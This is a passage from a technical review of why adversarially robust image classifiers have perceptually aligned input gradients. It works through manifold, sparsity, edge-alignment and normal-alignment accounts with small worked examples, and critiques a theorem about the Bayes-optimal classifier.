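To compute the same ratio with noise, let $u=(u_1,u_2)$ have independent coordinates with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The output changes by $3u_1+u_2$, whose average square is $9\sigma^2+\sigma^2=10\sigma^2$ because the cross term averages to zero. Off-manifold noise alone changes the output by $u_2$, whose average square is $\sigma^2$, so the ratio of off-manifold to total sensitivity is again $1/10$. On-manifold noise alone gives $9\sigma^2$, so the ratio of off-manifold to on-manifold sensitivity is $1/9$, which matches $\rho/(1-\rho)=0.1/0.9$. The fraction of the gradient's norm in tangent space is $F=3/\sqrt{10}\approx0.95$, and $1-F^2$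 is again $0.1$.

The same share applies to adversarial attacks. To a linear approximation, an attack of length $r$ changes the output by at most $r\sqrt{10}$, while an attack confined to off-manifold directions changes it by at most $r$. The squared ratio of the second bound to the first is $1/10$. In this limit, the ratio is the same whether "robust" refers to average noise or to the worst case.

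### What the small-noise limit leaves out

For larger perturbations, the equivalence can fail because the model is not linear. Suppose the output in the example is $3a+z+10z^2$, where $a$ is the tangent coordinate and $z$ the off-manifold one. At the origin the gradient is still $(3,1)$ and $\rho$ is still $1/10$. But the noise ratio is now

$$\frac{1+300\sigma^2}{10+300\sigma^2},$$

which is 0.10 for $\sigma=0.01$, 0.31 for $\sigma=0.1$ and 0.97 for $\sigma=1$. A gradient that is nearly tangent at the image itself does not guarantee insensitivity a short distance away. In image space, "small" is also more demanding than it sounds. On CIFAR-10, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel value has a total length of about $55\sigma$, so noise that is faint in each pixel may already be too long for the linear approximation.

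Srinivas and colleagues also discuss curved manifolds. On a circle of radius 1, a step straight down from the top leaves the manifold, but a step of length 2 ends at the bottom of the circle, on another data point, where a good classifier may have to give a different answer. A tangent step can also leave the manifold, since a horizontal step of length 1 from the top ends about 0.41 from the circle. A flatter manifold allows larger off-manifold noise without reaching other parts of the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be quite smooth. They cite a study by Shao, Kumar and Fletcher, who found mostly low curvature in the manifolds that deep generative models produce, which is only indirect evidence about photographs.

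Another gap is that the theorem on the Bayes-optimal classifier concerns the gradients of log probabilities, whereas Srinivas and colleagues plot the gradients of class scores, which the softmax converts into probabilities. If every score gradient lies in the tangent space, so does every log-probability gradient, because it is a linear combination of the score gradients. The converse fails because adding the same function of the image to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can move every score gradient out of the tangent space.

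The tangent space is also defined only at points on the manifold, so the equivalence applies to the gradient at a photograph. It does not explain how following the gradient from a noisy starting point can generate images, since that path begins far from any photograph. Explaining image generation this way requires also assuming that the model behaves similarly away from the data.

### How far off the manifold robust gradients are

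On MNIST32, Bordt and colleagues found mean fractions of 0.68 after adversarial training and 0.31 after ordinary training. An image with a fraction of 0.68 would have an off-manifold share of 0.54, and one with 0.31 would have a share of 0.90. The average share over all images cannot be higher than these figures, because the mean of a square is never smaller than the square of the mean.

Because $F$ lies between 0 and 1, $F^2$ never exceeds $F$, so the averages also have lower limits of $1-0.68=0.32$ and $1-0.31=0.69$. They could be near these limits only if $F$ were close to 0 or 1 for almost every image. A standard deviation of 0.1 in $F$ would reduce the upper figures by only 0.01.

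These figures were calculated, since Bordt and colleagues did not report $\rho$. Robust training has a large effect, because the two ranges do not overlap. However, the off-manifold part of a robust gradient may still be larger than the on-manifold part. Errors in estimating the manifold cannot explain this, because the images came from a decoder and their tangent spaces were known exactly. The difference between data and signal cannot explain it either, because Srinivas and colleagues regard plain handwritten digits as all signal.

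The robust network is far less sensitive to a typical off-manifold direction than to a typical tangent one, but the MNIST32 manifold has 1,014 off-manifold directions and only 10 tangent ones, so the small off-manifold contributions add up. At an image with $F=0.68$, each tangent direction holds on average $0.462/10\approx0.046$ of the squared gradient length and each off-manifold direction about $0.538/1014\approx0.0005$, a ratio of about 87. Together, the off-manifold directions still hold about half of the total. At $F=0.31$ the ratio is about 11, and for a random gradient it is 1. Srinivas and colleagues measured robustness on CIFAR-10 with on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of equal length. For small perturbations, this corresponds to the comparison per direction and not to the ratio in their definition.

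So a robust network does not ignore off-manifold directions entirely, and the hypothesis about appearance can hold only as a matter of degree. Srinivas and colleagues set no threshold for how much of a gradient must lie on the manifold before it looks aligned, and the threshold may be low. When Peng and colleagues trained a face-recognition network until its mean $F$ reached 0.406, the plotted gradients showed recognisable facial structure, even though the same two limits put the average off-manifold share between 0.59 and 0.84. One plausible reason is that the off-manifold part is spread over thousands of unrelated directions, so it looks like grain and viewers disregard it.

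### What the account adds to the tangent-space view

Bordt and colleagues treated adversarial training as one way to obtain tangent gradients. The main addition by Srinivas and colleagues is to attribute the alignment to robustness itself, whichever training method produces it. They call this a first explanation of perceptually aligned gradients. Kim and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019, but it concerned only adversarial training and the tilt of the decision boundary. The newer account also covers noise-based training and applies to every image, at any distance from the decision boundary.

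The other addition is a narrower manifold, the signal manifold, which includes only changes relevant to the label. In a photograph of a bird, slightly moving the leaves behind it keeps the image on the data manifold, because the result is still a natural photograph, but the movement carries no information about the species. Suppose a classifier's gradient at this image is $(3,2,1)$ along three perpendicular directions that respectively change the bird, change the leaves, and add static. Only the static is off the data manifold, so $\rho=1/14\approx0.07$. The leaves and the static are both off the signal manifold, so relative to it $\rho=5/14\approx0.36$.

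This repairs a weakness that Bordt and colleagues had noted, which is that tangent directions include changes to objects irrelevant to the label. But it also changes what needs explaining. A gradient that sharply outlines the leaves lies on the data manifold and would presumably look to most people like a meaningful part of the picture, yet the hypothesis about appearance implies that it is not perceptually aligned. Srinivas and colleagues avoid the conflict by counting the ability to ignore irrelevant regions as part of perceptual alignment, so the term covers more than how a gradient looks.

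Their main test of appearance compares a classifier's gradient with the *score*, the gradient of the log density of the data, which diffusion models estimate. This test cannot separate the two manifolds, because the score describes natural leaves as well as natural birds.

### The account as a premise

Some later work takes the account as established. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, a 2026 paper by Zaher and colleagues, uses it to justify a way of measuring distances between images. A counterfactual explanation is a small, meaningful change to an image that alters a classifier's prediction, such as one that turns a cat into a dog. Searches for counterfactuals often produce adversarial examples instead, which also alter the prediction with a small change, but not a meaningful one.

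To avoid this, Zaher and colleagues measure distance with an adversarially trained network. An image generator turns a code into an image, and the robust network processes that image. If $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activations in layer $k$ with respect to the pixels, and $N_k$ the number of those activations, the squared length of a small step $v$ is

$$\sum_k\frac{1}{N_k}\|J_kv\|^2 .$$

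Their method starts with a path of generated images from the input to a real example of the target class and minimises the path's length by this measure. It then lets the far end move towards the input, while a separate term in the objective keeps the classifier's prediction on the target class.

To justify the robust network, Zaher and colleagues write that Srinivas and colleagues showed that a classifier trained to be more robust off the data manifold than on it must have gradients close to the tangent space. The theorem proves only that this difference in robustness leads to such gradients. It is a hypothesis that the usual robust training objectives produce the difference, since none of them requires it. The distance also depends on the derivatives of hidden activations, while the hypothesis concerns a classifier's outputs.

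The account also fits poorly with Zaher and colleagues' description of their distance. They write that it is large along directions that robust training suppresses. But their formula measures a step by how much it changes the robust activations, so a step in a direction to which the robust network is insensitive has almost no length. If the path stays near natural images, the generator is probably the main reason, since every image on the path is one of its outputs.

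On photographs of animal faces, the method achieved a Fréchet Inception Distance of 8.3 (lower is better), against 12.7 for the best of four rival methods. Paths between images were also smoother with the robust network than with an ordinary one of the same design. Zaher and colleagues then measured the share of the squared length of the change from input to counterfactual that lay in the tangent space, which is $F^2$ for that change. In the feature space of a robust network, the share was 0.91, against at most 0.47 for the rivals. In pixel space, where Srinivas and colleagues define their tangent space, it was 0.65, and two of the rivals scored higher, at 0.68 and 0.82. The robust network's advantage therefore does not seem to come from changes that are more tangent to the manifold in pixel space.

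## Views that explain the clear gradients without a manifold

Attackers can sometimes reconstruct faces from a recognition network's training data by following its gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that during such attacks, the gradients of adversarially trained networks trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of a face, and offers the off-manifold account as a possible explanation. But such gradients also concentrate on few pixels, follow edges and resemble the input. Apart from the interpretation of robust gradients as scores, the main explanations that need no manifold each start from one of these three properties.

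### A penalty that favours few pixels

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at an image $x$. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, a limit known as an $\ell_\infty$ budget. For small $\epsilon$ the loss is nearly linear around the image, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\;\approx\;\ell(x)+\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\sum_i g_i\delta_i\;=\;\ell(x)+\epsilon\sum_i|g_i| .$$

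As in an attack on a class score, the best perturbation under an $\ell_\infty$ budget moves every pixel by $\epsilon$, so the worst-case loss is about the ordinary loss plus $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient $g$, the sum of its absolute entries. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the perturbation's total length, so the best perturbation points along $g$ and the added term is $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, in general, the added term is $\epsilon$ times the norm of $g$ that is dual to the budget's norm.

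*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) bounds the approximation's error by $\lambda\epsilon^2/2$ under an $\ell_2$ budget, where $\lambda$ limits how fast the loss gradient can change. A perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget can have an $\ell_2$ norm as large as $\epsilon\sqrt d$, so the same argument gives $\lambda d\epsilon^2/2$, which is much looser for large images.

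The approximation works well in practice. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet with an $\ell_1$ gradient penalty and no adversarial examples. Its accuracy under attack was lower than that of an adversarially trained network by 0.4 percentage points at a budget of 1/255, 1.2 points at 2/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255. The gap widens with the budget, as expected from the error term. But the result depends on the network. With the penalty, a ResNet-50 reached only 6.8% accuracy under attack with ReLU units, which make the gradient jump between linear pieces, against 30.0% with smooth units. Adversarial training gave 32% to 33% with either kind of unit.

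A small example shows why an $\ell_1$ penalty gives *sparse* gradients, ones with few large entries. Suppose a linear classifier, whose gradient is its weight vector, takes two pixels as input, and the first carries twice as much signal as the second. To separate the classes by a fixed margin, the weights must satisfy $w_1+0.5\,w_2=1$. The weights $(1,0)$ have an $\ell_1$ norm of 1 and the weights $(0.8,0.4)$ have an $\ell_1$ norm of 1.2, so the $\ell_1$ penalty drops the weaker pixel. Their $\ell_2$ norms are 1 and 0.89, so the $\ell_2$ penalty keeps both pixels, weighted in proportion to their signal.

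Lunk, Garreau and colleagues extended the argument to two-layer ReLU networks in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They consider two classes and minimise the loss plus a term for the worst-case change in output, weighted by the budget $\epsilon$, and ordinary weight decay. The theorem lets the number of training points and neurons grow while $\epsilon$ and the weight decay shrink to zero at matched rates. For example, with $n$ points, the network may have $n$ neurons and both parameters may equal $n^{-1/3}$. Almost surely, some subsequence of the best networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, it minimises

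$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\mu(x)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B},$$

where $\mu$ is the density of the data, $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget, and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the weights of a very wide network must be to represent $f$. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the $\ell_2$ norm replaces the $\ell_1$ norm.

Besides covering only simple networks, the theorem assumes that the data have positive density everywhere in their region, which rules out data confined to a low-dimensional surface. The penalty also affects only the choice among classifiers that tie for the lowest expected loss. Cross-entropy, the standard loss in image classification, is strictly convex, so under the theorem's assumptions only one classifier attains the lowest expected loss and the penalty has no effect. Ties can occur with other losses, such as the absolute error at inputs where both labels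 are equally likely. For practical networks with a positive budget, the explanation therefore rests mainly on the first-order approximation and on experiments.

Lunk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several $\ell_\infty$ budgets and examined already trained ImageNet networks. Even small budgets, which reduced accuracy only slightly, lowered the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient and moved more of its entries close to zero, though few were exactly zero. The researchers also measured Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 when all entries have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is non-zero. It rose with the $\ell_\infty$ budget but fell slightly as the $\ell_2$ budget grew, as the theory would suggest.

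The effect is less impressive in the test with two-layer networks, the setting closest to the theorem. On frogs and ships from CIFAR-10, Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the proposed objective. A vector of 3,072 independent Gaussian values has a sparsity of about 0.21. Adversarial training therefore made the gradient about as sparse as Gaussian noise, so sparsity alone could not make it look like a frog or a ship.

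Older results also disagree. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, proved that $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training tends to give sparse attributions in one-layer models, and found that it gave much sparser ones than $\ell_1$ regularisation in image networks. But Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, penalised the input gradient directly and found that an $\ell_1$ penalty did not give significantly sparser gradients on images than an $\ell_2$ penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found more near-zero entries after adversarial training than after their $\ell_1$ penalty, and traced almost all of the difference to the green channel. The first-order argument treats the two methods as equivalent and gives no reason for the green channel to differ.

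Unlike the manifold accounts, the sparsity account predicts that the shape of the attacker's budget determines what the gradient looks like. Gong and colleagues use this to design gradients, which requires no knowledge of the data manifold. A budget that limits the length of the perturbation within each patch of the image penalises the gradient patch by patch, so the gradient should highlight whole patches instead of scattered pixels. A budget with a different weight for each pixel can steer the gradient towards the places where experts look.

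Individual directions also rank differently under these accounts. Brightening all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally is plausibly on-manifold, while changing a single value is almost entirely off-manifold. If both changes have Euclidean length 1, their $\ell_1$ norms are about 55 and 1, so an $\ell_1$ penalty discourages the first far more than the second.

Clear gradients do not require sparsity, because they also appear without an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Bordt and colleagues obtained more tangent gradients on MNIST32 with an $\ell_2$ budget, and Kaur and colleagues generated recognisable objects with Gaussian noise. More sparsity is also not always better. *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in $\ell_{\infty}$-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) treats the uneven attributions that $\ell_\infty$ training produces as a defect that makes models less reliable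 under practical disturbances such as random noise. It proposes training the robust network to keep its input gradients similar in direction to those of an ordinary network.

### Gradients that follow edges

A more visual description is that clear gradients tend to be larger at edges. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made an edge map of each image with Sobel filters, which estimate how fast the image changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel, by adding the squares of the two values. They then correlated the logarithm of this map with the logarithm of the gradient's magnitude over the image's pixels, and averaged the correlations over 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The average was about −0.45 for an ordinarily trained Swin Transformer and +0.56 for two robust ones. The ordinary network was most sensitive in flat regions, where a faint pattern has no bearing on the picture's content.

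They next tested whether alignment with edges could itself make a network robust. Their training objective rewards a high cosine similarity between the gradient of a class score and the edge map. For each image, the method draws the class at random, favouring classes to which the network assigns high probability.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack (4/255) | Edge correlation, class score | Edge correlation, loss |
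|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| $\ell_1$ gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.16% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Edge alignment | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 | +0.39 |

Edge alignment reached about 62% of adversarial training's accuracy under attack, even though cosine similarity ignores the gradient's length. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues consider this significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

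Alternatively, the network could become robust because its class gradients become alike, whether or not edges are informative. The edge map is the same for every class, so the objective pushes the gradients of all likely classes towards one picture. A prediction depends on differences between class scores, where any gradient they share cancels out. The correlations fit this explanation. The loss gradient, which depends only on these differences, had a correlation of +0.39 with edges, against +0.61 for the class score gradient. Aligning the loss gradient with edges did not give good results.

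The edge description also makes predictions without a manifold. Edges can be computed for any image, including one unlike anything in nature, where the tangent space is undefined. They also include the outlines of irrelevant objects. If a robust gradient follows edges, it should trace the leaves behind a bird as readily as the bird, whereas under the signal-manifold account it should ignore the leaves. The reported correlations do not distinguish between the two accounts because the edge map covers the whole photograph. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspect that the edge map understates the relationship between gradients and edges for this reason.

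In other respects, edges and tangent directions overlap. When a picture shifts sideways by a fraction of a pixel, each pixel value changes in proportion to the horizontal rate of change at that pixel. A slightly shifted photograph is still a natural image, so the horizontal Sobel response approximates a tangent direction, as does the vertical one. The edge map is the sum of the squares of these two responses. A gradient made of small shifts would therefore be tangent and concentrated on edges, although the edge map itself, which has no negative values, need not be tangent.

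### Too few images to reveal a manifold

In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) question whether the manifold is relevant when training data are scarce. A smooth surface helps a network only if the examples lie close enough together to reveal it. Some tasks, such as arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, have no such surface.

They describe a classifier with $C$ classes through its *Jacobian* $J_x$, the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of the $C$ class scores. Near an image, a network with ReLU units is exactly linear, so $f(x)=J_xx+b_x$ for some offset $b_x$. By their first definition, a classifier is *normal-aligned* to a dataset if at every training point $x_i$ there is a vector $c_i$ with

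$$J_{x_i}=c_i\,x_i^\top .$$

Every class gradient at that point is then a multiple of the image, so the Jacobian has rank one. A dataset is *sparse* for a family of classifiers if some normal-aligned members of the family can change the loss at each training point independently of the other points.

Theorem 1 assumes sparse data, a convex, differentiable, non-negative loss, and a bound on the squared size of the Jacobian plus that of the offset at each training point. Under these assumptions, the classifier with the lowest training loss is normal-aligned, because a gradient component perpendicular to $x_i$ counts toward the bound but contributes nothing to the output at $x_i$. Similarly, in the two-pixel example above, the weights with the smallest $\ell_2$ length were $(0.8,0.4)$, proportional to the signal $(1,0.5)$.

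Theorem 2 states that this classifier also has the greatest possible local robustness. Let $w$ be the gradient of the correct class score minus that of a rival, and $b$ the difference between their offsets. The distance from $x$ to the boundary between the two classes is

$$\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\|w\|}\;\le\;\|x\|+\frac{|b|}{\|w\|}\;\le\;\|x\|+\lambda ,$$

where the theorem assumes that $|b|/\|w\|$ is at most $\lambda$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first bound is attainable only if $w$ points along $x$. The assumption about $\lambda$ excludes a constant classifier, which no perturbation can fool but which is useless. The result is local because it extends the linear piece at $x$ indefinitely, while a real network changes slope elsewhere.

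In a network without offsets, gradient components perpendicular to a training image do not affect the output there, so ordinary training provides no signal to remove them. Random noise added to the image makes these components change the output, so a smoothness penalty can remove them. This would explain why penalties that treat all directions alike remove noise from gradients, since the noise could consist of components that ordinary training left in place. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer some support. They found that gradient norms differed strikingly between training and test images, and suggested that away from the training data networks may revert to the gradient properties of a random initialisation.

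Walker and colleagues trained a four-layer network on 2,000 handwritten digits with different amounts of data augmentation to see when normal alignment appears. At full strength, the augmentation rotated the digits by up to 30 degrees, shifted them by up to a fifth of the image and added noise. The cosine between each image and the direction to which the network was most sensitive fell as augmentation increased, which they attribute to a denser sample of images. In a second experiment, with adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, alignment rose with network size for a fixed amount of data.

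Their construction of a normal-aligned network shows why density matters. It has one neuron for each training image, active only for that image. If images have length 1 and a neuron's image has inner product $m$ with the closest other image, the neuron outputs $(1-m)/2$ on its own image. For $m=0.5$, the neuron needs an output weight of 4 to produce a score of 1. For $m=0.98$, it needs a weight of 100, which weight decay discourages.

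However, the augmentation experiment is hard to interpret as evidence about perceptually aligned gradients, because it cannot separate the effect of noise, which is itself a form of robust training, from the effects of rotations and shifts. Also, the theorems are about training points, whereas people usually observe clear gradients on test images.

Normal alignment makes a much narrower prediction than the manifold accounts. A normal-aligned gradient must be a multiple of the image itself, so it shows the same picture for every class up to scale and sign, whereas a tangent gradient may point in any of $k$ directions. It should also be strongest wherever pixel values are large, including in a bright, empty sky. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a positive correlation between gradients and edges, which suggests that normal alignment is at best part of the explanation for photographs. *DeepDefense*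 (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) trains gradients to point along the input, which is a separate matter from whether robust training produces this alignment by itself.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Slightly dimming a natural image $x$ replaces it with $(1-t)x$ for a small $t$, which is a step along $-x$. If the dimmed images are still natural, and so lie on the data manifold, then $x$ is itself a tangent direction at that point. A gradient proportional to $x$ then lies entirely in the tangent space, with $F=1$ and $\rho=0$. On this reasoning, a normal-aligned classifier has perfectly on-manifold gradients at its training points, even if it learned nothing about any other direction on the manifold.

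The premise is plausible for photographs but doubtful for handwritten digits, on which Walker and colleagues ran their augmentation experiment. If every digit in a dataset has strokes of about the same brightness, a dimmed digit is outside the data. The direction of $x$ also depends on how the pixels are encoded. Shrinking $x$ darkens the picture if values run from 0 to 1, but fades it towards grey, lowering the contrast, if they run from −1 to 1. Either change may be natural, but a theorem about the input vector applies to whichever one the network's encoding produces.

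A gradient along $x$ can also point partly off the signal manifold, because dimming a photograph of a bird dims the leaves behind it too. If the leaves make up 60% of the image's squared length, and dimming the bird alone stays on the signal manifold, the gradient has $\rho=0.6$ relative to that manifold. So normal alignment fits the tangent-space hypothesis of Bordt and colleagues, but it fits the stricter version of Srinivas and colleagues only if the image has no background.

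The sparsity account is compatible with the manifold accounts on what training removes, but less so on what it keeps. In the tilted-boundary example, the gradient $(1,10)$ has an off-manifold part that barely helps classification. Removing it cuts the $\ell_1$ norm from 11 to 1 and the $\ell_2$ norm from about 10 to 1, so both penalties eliminate it. When several on-manifold directions are useful, an $\ell_1$ penalty favors those that change few pixels, while an $\ell_2$ penalty has no such preference.

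## Does the best possible classifier have gradients along the manifold?

Srinivas and colleagues call accurate networks that are robust to off-manifold noise "Bayes-aligned", based on their theorem that the input gradients of the Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold. If the theorem fails, robust training may still make gradients tangent to the manifold, but that would no longer bring a network closer to the best possible classifier. Two steps of the proof need conditions that the theorem does not state.

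### No values off the manifold

If all classes are equally common, the Bayes-optimal classifier outputs

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y=i)}{\sum_j p(x\mid y=j)} .$$

Suppose that every image lies exactly on the data manifold. Off the manifold, the density of every class is zero and the formula gives 0/0. All classifiers that output the true probabilities on the manifold are then equally good, whatever they do elsewhere. If all data have $z=0$, the tilted classifier $f=a+tz$ from the boundary example makes the same predictions on the data for every $t$, so the off-manifold part of its gradient is arbitrary.

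Robustness is largely about behaviour off the manifold, so Srinivas and colleagues add noise to the data. They use the distribution represented by a denoising autoencoder with a random decoder, which gives every point in pixel space a positive density. They acknowledge that other perturbed distributions are possible and pick this one for convenience, but the choice matters because the noise alone determines how the best classifier behaves off the manifold.

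### Signal, distractor and the proof

Srinivas and colleagues define signal and distractor using a mask $m(x)$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each pixel of an image $x$. Among all masks for which $x\odot(1-m(x))$ is statistically independent of the label, they choose the one that assigns 1 to the fewest pixels on average. The signal is the part of the image this mask keeps, $x\odot m(x)$, and the distractor is the rest, $x\odot(1-m(x))$. In photographs of cats and dogs whose backgrounds are unrelated to the animal, the signal is roughly the animal.

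The mask must cover the animal and enough of its surroundings to hide its outline. Otherwise, it would leave a cat-shaped or dog-shaped hole in the background that would reveal the label.

The proof uses the *density score* of each class $i$, which is the gradient of the class's log density, $s_i(x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y=i)$. The density score differs from the class score that a network outputs.

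1. *Differentiate the log probability.* The logarithm of the formula above is $\log p(x\mid y=i)-\log\sum_j p(x\mid y=j)$. The gradient of the second logarithm is the average of the density scores, weighted by the probability of each class given the image. Hence
$$\nabla_x\log p(y=i\mid x)=s_i(x)-\sum_j p(y=j\mid x)\,s_j(x).$$

2. *Place the gradient in the tangent space.* Srinivas and colleagues state that all density scores are tangent to the data manifold "by definition", because the class densities define the manifold. A linear combination of tangent vectors is tangent.

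3. *Remove the distractor.* The distractor is independent of the label, so they give every density score the same distractor part, $d(x)$. With class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the distractor part of the gradient is $d-(0.7+0.2+0.1)\,d=0$.

What remains is on the signal manifold, and the equivalence theorem then makes the classifier insensitive to off-manifold noise.

With two classes $A$ and $B$, the formula in step 1 simplifies to $p(B\mid x)\,(s_A-s_B)$. This points in the same direction as $s_A-s_B$, the gradient of the log-ratio $\log\,[p(A\mid x)/p(B\mid x)]$. The direction depends only on the difference between the density scores, so the theorem could hold even if the individual scores are not tangent to the manifold.

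### Two classes on one line

Near the manifold, density scores are usually far from tangent. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) proved that, as the noise shrinks, the tangent part of the score at a point close to the manifold becomes negligible relative to the perpendicular part, so the score points straight at the nearest point on the manifold. They used this to estimate the manifold's dimension by collecting scores at many noisy copies of a data point and counting the directions in which the scores had almost no component. For spheres of dimension 10 and 50 in a 100-dimensional space, they obtained 11 and 51. For a flat surface, *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) gives the perpendicular part as the displacement from the surface, reversed and divided by a term for the noise level.

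The theorem can survive this, as an example in the plane shows. Let $u$ run along a line and $v$ across it. Class $A$ has the density $N(+1,1)$ along the line and class $B$ has $N(-1,1)$. Both have Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$ across it. The noise terms cancel in the log-ratio:

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid A)}{p(x\mid B)}=-\frac{(u-1)^2}{2}+\frac{(u+1)^2}{2}=2u .$$

The gradient is $(2,0)$ everywhere, so it points exactly along the line. At $(0.5,\,0.03)$ with $s=0.1$, the density scores are $(0.5,-3)$ for $A$ and $(-1.5,-3)$ for $B$. Both are mostly perpendicular to the line, but their perpendicular components are equal and cancel when the scores are subtracted. So the conclusion of step 2 is correct here, although the reason given is not.

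### Two classes on parallel lines

Now put class $A$ on the line $v=+1$ and class $B$ on the line $v=-1$, with the same distribution along each line and the same noise variance $s^2$ across it. The terms in $u$ cancel instead:

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid A)}{p(x\mid B)}=-\frac{(v-1)^2}{2s^2}+\frac{(v+1)^2}{2s^2}=\frac{2v}{s^2}.$$

The gradient is $(0,\,2/s^2)$, which is perpendicular to both lines, so the best possible classifier has an off-manifold share of $\rho=1$. At a noise-free image of class $A$, the density score of $A$ is tangent to the line of class $A$, as the proof assumes. The density score of $B$ is not tangent, because the image is far from the line of class $B$. With $s=0.1$, the perpendicular part of $B$'s score is −200.

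In the ordinary sense this classifier is very robust. Changing its prediction on a noise-free image takes a perturbation of length at least 1, which is ten times the standard deviation of the noise. It also makes almost no errors, whereas the best classifier for two classes on one line is right only 84% of the time. It fails the relative test because the only useful direction is off the manifold, and any accurate classifier must use it.

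The example also bears on the hypothesis about appearance. The gradient points from one class to the other, so if the lines were surfaces of handwritten 3s and 8s, it would show the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. Many people would find that meaningful, even though the gradient is perpendicular to both surfaces. Bordt and colleagues did find such a pattern in the tangent part of the attribution for an image of a 3, where the regions that would complete an 8 counted against the prediction. But all their digits came from a single decoder, so the 3s and 8s lay on one surface by construction.

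### The missing condition

The two examples differ in whether the classes share a manifold. For the gradient to stay tangent near a shared manifold, both classes must also become less likely at the same rate away from it. Suppose both lie near the line $v=0$, with noise in $v$ of standard deviation 0.1 for $A$ and 0.2 for $B$. The gradient of the log-ratio is then $(2,-75v)$. It is tangent to the line at $v=0$, but at $v=0.03$ more than half of its squared length is perpendicular to the line.

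Small departures from a shared manifold matter too. Take the example with one line and move class $A$ up by $a$ and class $B$ down by $a$. The gradient becomes

$$\left(2,\ \frac{2a}{s^2}\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{(a/s^2)^2}{1+(a/s^2)^2}.$$

With $a=0.01$, the lines are 0.02 apart, compared with a spread of 1 along them. The off-manifold share is 0.06 for $s=0.2$, 0.50 for $s=0.1$ and 0.94 for $s=0.05$. The best classifier's gradients can therefore be nearly tangent or nearly perpendicular to the lines for the same data, depending on how much noise the analyst adds. With less noise, the lines must be closer together for the gradients to stay nearly tangent.

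Bordt and colleagues had stated a version of this condition a year before the theorem, in an appendix to their 2022 paper. There they discuss an earlier proposal by Srinivas and Fleuret, that gradients are more interpretable the better the density model implicit in a classifier matches the true class densities. To connect this with tangent spaces, they assume that

$$p(x\mid y=i)=h\big(\|x-x_{\mathcal M}\|\big)\;p_{\mathcal M}(x_{\mathcal M}\mid y=i)\quad\text{for every class } i,$$

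where $x_{\mathcal M}$ is the point on the manifold closest to $x$, $p_{\mathcal M}$ is the class density on the manifold, and $h$ describes how the density falls with distance. There is one manifold and one $h$ for all classes, which they call a simplifying assumption.

If $h$ is constant within a thin band around the manifold, density scores are tangent throughout the band. If $h$ is Gaussian, they are tangent only on the manifold itself. Elsewhere, as Bordt and colleagues point out, the decay of the density can dominate the score, but the decay is the same for every class. They therefore propose replacing $\log p(x\mid y=i)$ with

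$$\log\frac{p(x\mid y=i)}{p(x)},$$

in which $h$ cancels, so that the gradient is tangent. By Bayes' rule, with equally common classes, this quantity is the log probability of class $i$ given $x$ plus a constant. The appendix thus contains a proof of step 2 for the Bayes-optimal classifier, with the condition written out. The later paper has "by definition" in its place.

The appendix is not quite exact for curved manifolds. If the data lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 and the analyst adds a little Gaussian noise, the density score at a point on the circle points towards the centre and has length about one half. To first approximation, this inward component is the same for every class on the circle, so it cancels as well.

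An optimal classifier is not guaranteed to be robust in the ordinary sense either. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2021) built realistic image datasets for which they could efficiently compute the Bayes-optimal classifier. They derived conditions on the data under which this classifier provably resists attack, and showed that it has adversarial examples when the class distributions have certain asymmetries.

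### Do image classes share a surface?

The best defense of the theorem is that natural images may form one connected surface. A camera that pans from a frog to a ship records a natural image at every moment, so a path of natural images connects the two. The example of parallel lines would then be artificial.

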